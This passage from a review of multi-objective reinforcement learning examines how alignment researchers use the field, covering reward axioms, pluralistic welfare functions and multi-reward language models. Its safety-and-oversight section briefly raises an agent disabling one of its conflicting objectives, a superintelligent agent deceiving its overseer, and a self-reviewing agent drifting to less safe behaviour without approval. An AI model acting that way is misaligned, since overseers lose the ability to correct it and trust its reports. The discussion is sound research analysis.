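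The combination worked in the experiment, but under favourable conditions. Mossalam and colleagues changed the values of the treasures so that the best route to each one belonged to the convex coverage set, which left no treasure in E's position. The method also loses its guarantee when it uses learning, because nobody can say how far a trained network is from the best policy. The calculation of possible improvement then becomes a rule of thumb for ordering the calls.

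### The size of the set and the work of choosing

More objectives usually mean more policies to keep. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated hopping robot. PGMORL, an older method that stores a separate network for every policy worth keeping, kept 206 policies when the robot had two objectives and 4,023 when it had three.

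One remedy is to train a network that takes both the state and the weights as input, so that it can represent many policies. Axel Abels, Roijers and three colleagues did this for a Q-network in 2019. Shi and colleagues divide the possible weights into regions and train one such network for each. They periodically predict which weights would most improve the set of policies and train on those next, favoring weights whose effect is uncertain.

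Shi and colleagues tested the method on six robot-control tasks with three random seeds each. On the three-objective hopping task, it needed 108 stored networks, compared with 4,023 for PGMORL. They measured quality by hypervolume, the size of the region of value vectors, above a fixed reference point, that the discovered policies match or dominate. On this task their method reached 34.1 billion and PGMORL 6.3 billion. Most of that difference has little to do with varying the weights, since a simpler version that trained each network on one fixed set of weights reached 26.4 billion. They credit a more stable training algorithm as well as the division into regions. Hypervolume also tended to rise when they ran the trained networks on a finer range of weights without further training, which is better evidence for the weight input.

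These networks still maximise weighted sums. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) replace the sum with a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff function, which penalises large shortfalls from an ideal point. For problems small enough to write out as a table, they prove that each setting of the preferences leads to exactly one value vector on the Pareto front, and that this vector changes continuously with the preferences.

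They then trained a neural network version on eight tasks with discrete actions, using eight seeds and two million steps per task, and ranked it on each task against four rival methods and a simpler variant of their own. Its average rank for hypervolume was 1.75, while the four rivals ranged from 3.75 to 4.25. On expected utility, which is closer to what a user cares about, its lead was much smaller, with an average rank of 3.12 against 3.38 for the best rival, and the margins of error were wide. The proof also allows policies that randomise. In the mining example, such policies can achieve the average of A and C, which dominates E, so the method would not return E to the company with the gold contract.

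Storing the policies more compactly does not make it easier for a person to choose among them. If the weights become known later, a computer can apply them to thousands of value vectors instantly. But a patient or a committee cannot compare 4,023 alternatives, and if the user has to enter weights into a network, they must make exactly the hypothetical judgement that Roijers and colleagues wanted to spare people. To avoid that, a designer would have to run the network with a range of weights, show the user the result of each, and decide how many to show.

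## What writers on AI alignment took from this work

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, list *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) among the works that then adopted it. Vamplew and Dazeley also co-wrote the survey, and the 2018 paper applies the survey's question to ethics instead of timetables and mines.

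### Ethics, law and safety as utility functions

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues examine the ethical, legal and safety frameworks that people have proposed for constraining capable AI systems. All of these frameworks require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. A designer can write each framework as a utility function, and the usual approach is then to maximise expected utility by taking the action with the highest utility on average. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this approach gives too little support when factors conflict. They propose keeping a separate utility for each factor and choosing the action by a nonlinear rule.

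A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates why the rule might have to be nonlinear. Suppose its designer subtracts 5 points from its earnings for every unit of harm. A run that earns 100 and does 10 units of harm scores 50, which beats a harmless run that earns 20. If the designer raises the penalty to 10 points, the harmless run wins by 20 to 0, but a run that earns 300 and does the same harm scores 200. Whatever the penalty, large enough earnings outweigh the harm. A nonlinear rule that rejects every run above a harm limit and ranks the rest by earnings avoids this problem.

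This is a good argument against weighted sums, but expected utility does not require one. The designer could give every run above the limit a utility of −1,000 and every other run a utility equal to its earnings. Each run then has a single utility, and the robot can maximise the average. The designer must also choose between SER and ESR, because under a limit on average harm, nine harmless runs can offset a disastrous one.

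### The reply to "Reward is enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" that all intelligence, natural or artificial, can be explained as a means of maximising reward. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, or build a corporation.

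Three of the survey's four authors, Vamplew, Roijers and Dazeley, wrote the reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) with nine other researchers. Whiteson was not a co-author. The reply compares the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. It recommends separate rewards for factors such as safety and ethics. This helps only if the agent comes to pursue those factors. Jha and colleagues note that an AI system's goals may differ from the ones its designers specified. This could happen with several rewards as well as with one.

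The reply cites the survey when discussing the limits of scalar rewards and learning several policies at once. It cites the book only for the idea that a deployed system could use a utility function to make trade-offs. Some of the reply's claims follow from the survey, and others conflict with it.

The claim that weighted sums miss some trade-offs comes directly from the survey, but the reply leaves out a condition. A user who cares about averages and accepts random choice loses nothing, because mixture policies cover the missed trade-offs. The reply also describes its opponents' position too narrowly. Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and also "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities", which are not weighted sums.

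The claim that vector rewards let an agent adapt faster applies the survey's unknown-weights scenario to society's priorities instead of the price of pollution credits. When those priorities change, an agent that has learned a set of policies can switch between them, while an agent trained on one fixed reward has to learn again. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post about the reply, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley give climate change, animal rights and public health as issues on which people's preferences have changed quickly. But switching works only if the agent was already measuring what people now care about. A farm robot trained on yield and cost has no policy for animal welfare, however many trade-offs between yield and cost it has stored.

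The reply departs from the survey on lexicographic orderings, such as safety strictly before comfort. Vamplew and colleagues point out that these have no scalar form, and they describe human moral values as "incommensurable", meaning that the values share no common measure, whereas the survey assumes that the user's utility is ultimately a single number. Yet the reply also has the agent maximise "some measure of utility", and according to the forum post, the recommended agent turns its vectors into single numbers too. Because it does so internally, after receiving the rewards, it is still the kind of agent the survey describes.

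An agent with a truly lexicographic ordering would be different, and not obviously better. If it put safety first and had to choose between a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone and one with a two-in-a-billion chance, it would choose the first even if that policy achieved nothing else.

Vamplew and colleagues also cite biology as evidence against a single objective. An animal's brain may value food and water on something like a common scale, but their relative values change when the animal is hungry or thirsty. However, hunger is part of the animal's state, and an ordinary reward function can depend on the state, so the example is better evidence against fixed weights than against a single objective.

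### What a single reward requires

According to Vamplew and colleagues, Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Bowling and colleagues provide a way to test that opinion. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are records of everything that was observed and done, and of lotteries over histories. They prove that a single reward can represent the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

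- Completeness: the ranking compares every pair of lotteries, even if it places them level.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

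Bowling and colleagues add temporal indifference. Putting the same first step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their values by a discount that depends only on that step. The value of a history then has the familiar form

u(step followed by h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the history, r is the reward and γ is the discount, which may vary from step to step.

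Bowling and colleagues consider an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. They accept that several rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot, but note that these additional goals break at least one axiom. They demonstrate this with a limit on an average, which the bus network from the first section can also illustrate. Suppose the operator wants to lose as little of the passengers' time as possible while using at most 6,000 pollution credits a day on average. Timetable A costs €40,000 in lost time but exceeds the limit by needing 10,000 credits, so timetable B, which costs €50,000 and needs 5,000 credits, is better. Now suppose the operator tosses a coin each day to choose between one of these and C, which costs €68,000 and needs 2,000 credits. Mixing A with C gives averages of €54,000 and exactly 6,000 credits, while mixing B with C gives €59,000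 and 3,500 credits. Both mixtures stay within the limit, so the one with A is now better, which breaks the independence axiom.

The same axioms can be applied to the other kinds of preference in the survey and the later papers.

| What the user wants | Axiom that fails | Can one reward reproduce the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum | None | Yes |
| Highest average of a nonlinear utility of single runs (ESR) | Temporal indifference, in general | Yes, if the reward can depend on running totals |
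| Highest nonlinear utility of the average run (SER) | Independence | No |
| Best result within a limit on an average | Independence and continuity | No |
| Strict priority for one objective | Continuity | No |
| Whatever a majority prefers, when majorities go in a circle | Transitivity | No |
| A choice between values that the user cannot compare | Completeness | No |

So Sutton's remark is too strong unless one also accepts the disputable claim that every reasonable goal obeys the axioms. An operator with a yearly pollution budget has a sensible reason to prefer the mixture with A, since unused credits on one day make up for extra ones used on another. Independence is easier to defend when the limit concerns injuries, because one person's safe day does not compensate another for an accident.

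The theorem does not affect the survey's other two scenarios, because a suitable reward can exist even if the designer cannot write it down in advance.

### Safety and oversight

A commenter on a forum essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert asked whether their multi-objective method was just "single-objective RL [reinforcement learning] with a more complicated objective". If an agent uses a function S to turn a vector V into a number, one can call S(V) its objective. The commenter still saw value in keeping V, because a person can inspect it and can change S while the agent is running. This is close to the survey's position that the main benefit of separate objectives is that someone can combine them later.

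Smith and colleagues tested one choice of S on BreakableBottles, a toy problem for studying agents meant to have little impact on their surroundings. Earlier agents first reached a threshold level of safety, then maximised performance. The new agent trades off safety and performance continuously, and counts losses more heavily than gains of the same size. It solved the problem faster than the agent with the threshold.

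The function 1 − e^(−x), applied to each objective before adding, behaves in roughly this way. An action that gains 4 in performance and loses 2 in safety scores about −5.4, while one that gains 0.5 in each scores about 0.8. A plain sum would rank the first action higher, with a score of 2 against 1. The function still allows small sacrifices. Gaining 2 in performance and losing 0.1 in safety scores about 0.76, above the 0 for doing nothing, whereas a threshold that allowed no loss of safety would rule out that action.

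Faster learning on one toy problem is weak evidence about safety in general. Smith and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems: the designer has to put the objectives on comparable scales, more objectives may make an agent's behaviour harder to predict, and an agent whose objectives conflict might have an incentive to disable one of them. Vamplew and colleagues offer some practical support for using several objectives. In their work on side effects, it sometimes took much more time and effort to tune a single-objective agent until it was safe.

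The proposals for oversight draw more on the practical guide by Hayes and colleagues than on the survey. Vamplew and colleagues adopt the guide's review-and-adjust cycle, in which the agent learns a set of policies, someone selects one, the agent carries it out, and an overseer reviews the result. The overseer can then select another policy, ask for more training or add an objective. Keeping a separate value for each objective also lets the agent give more useful explanations, for example that going left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone.

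This is a natural extension of decision support, but it relies on the overseer's judgement. Vamplew and colleagues allow the overseer to be another AI system or even the agent itself, and they acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive a human overseer. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose giving the agent most of the reviewer's work. The agent would start with a default policy and infer from the user's facial expressions or tone of voice which objective had fallen short. It would then switch to a policy that suited the user better.

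Such an agent would spare users from choosing among thousands of policies, a problem the book's methods leave open. But users would no longer check the choice, and an agent that misread annoyance as a wish for speed could gradually become less safe without anyone's approval. Harland and colleagues recognise that self-review may hide problems, and suggest that the agent explain its changes. They also note that the agent can correct itself only after behaving badly.

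### Language models trained on several rewards

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores complete responses according to human preferences. Some now use several reward models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with separate rewards for accuracy, relevance and completeness, or for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and one system with 19 objectives. The paper cites the survey only to support the point that a weighted sum turns an MOMDP into an ordinary problem.

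One method they describe trains a copy of the model for each objective, then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. This creates a new model rather than a mixture policy. A mixture policy's average results would lie on the straight line between those of the copies, but the new model's results may be better or worse than that.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that weighted sums cannot find policies in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, where the front dips below the line between two neighbouring policies. They cite a 2008 paper by Vamplew and others for this. But language models normally sample their words at random, so the survey's result about random choice applies to them too.

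In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, a security expert asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. With invented scores for helpfulness and safety, a complete attack program gets (10, 0), a refusal gets (0, 10), and a tool that only checks the expert's own system gets (4, 4). Like the mixed mining site, the checking tool is not the best response under any weights. A model that writes the attack program half the time and refuses half the time averages (5, 5), which is better on both scores.

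The random model is terrible for anyone who cares about individual responses, because half its answers are dangerous and the other half are useless. Bao and colleagues describe a similar failure, where a model alternates between complying too readily and ignoring the context of the request. Their conclusion is right for safety because each response matters more than the shape of the front.

The trainer in this example can still use a scalar reward. A reward model scores the whole response at once, so there are no rewards from separate steps to add up, and the trainer can multiply the two scores and use the product as the reward. The product ranks the checking tool first. Separate rewards become more useful when the trade-off may change after training, or when a model works as an agent over many steps and small harms accumulate.

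Bao and colleagues also tested how current models handle such conflicts. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting objectives, disagreement among the people affected, or missing information, and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised the difficulty and dealt with it properly, or 27.2% if partial successes count. The test does not compare ways of training, so it does not show that training with several rewards would solve the problem.

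### Whose utility counts

The survey usually refers to "the user", but an AI system may affect millions of people who want different things. In 2019 Roxana Rădulescu, Patrick Mannion, Roijers and Ann Nowé extended the utility-based approach to settings with several agents, where it matters whether the participants share one utility function or each have their own. Ordinary games with one payoff per player always have a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Vamplew and colleagues mention that games with several payoffs per player may have none, even if all the players know each other's utility functions.

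Research on pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems serve people with different values, and treats this as a problem of aggregation. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues suggest making each person's utility a separate objective and combining the utilities with a welfare function. One candidate, the generalised Gini function, sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. Another, Nash welfare, multiplies them and takes a root.

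Suppose policy P gives two residents utilities of 8 and 1, while Q gives them 4 each. P has the higher total, 9 to 8. A Gini function with a weight of 0.9 on the lower utility and 0.1 on the higher ranks Q first, by 4 to 1.7. Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, also ranks Q first, by 16 to 8. If we record the second resident's utility in units one-tenth the size, P gives (8, 10) and Q gives (4, 40). The Gini function then ranks P first, by 8.2 to 7.6, although nobody's preferences have changed. Nash welfare still ranks Q first, and Vamplew, Foale and colleagues mention this insensitivity to scale as an advantage. But Nash welfare does depend on where zero lies. If we add 10 to the second resident's original utilities, the products become 88 for P and 56 for Q, so P ranks first.

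So somebody has to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's, and computing a coverage set does not settle that question. The alternative is to show people a set of policies and let them vote, but Vamplew, Foale and colleagues warn that this takes time and has the known problems of voting. Giving each person a separate objective could also mean thousands of objectives, while most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few, typically two to four.

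Bao and colleagues add that keeping trade-offs visible does not make them legitimate. In their example, a hospital employee asks an AI system for an urgent briefing about a suspected leak of patient data. The system could use a multi-objective method to balance speed, usefulness, privacy and accuracy well, and still hand over records that the employee had no right to see.
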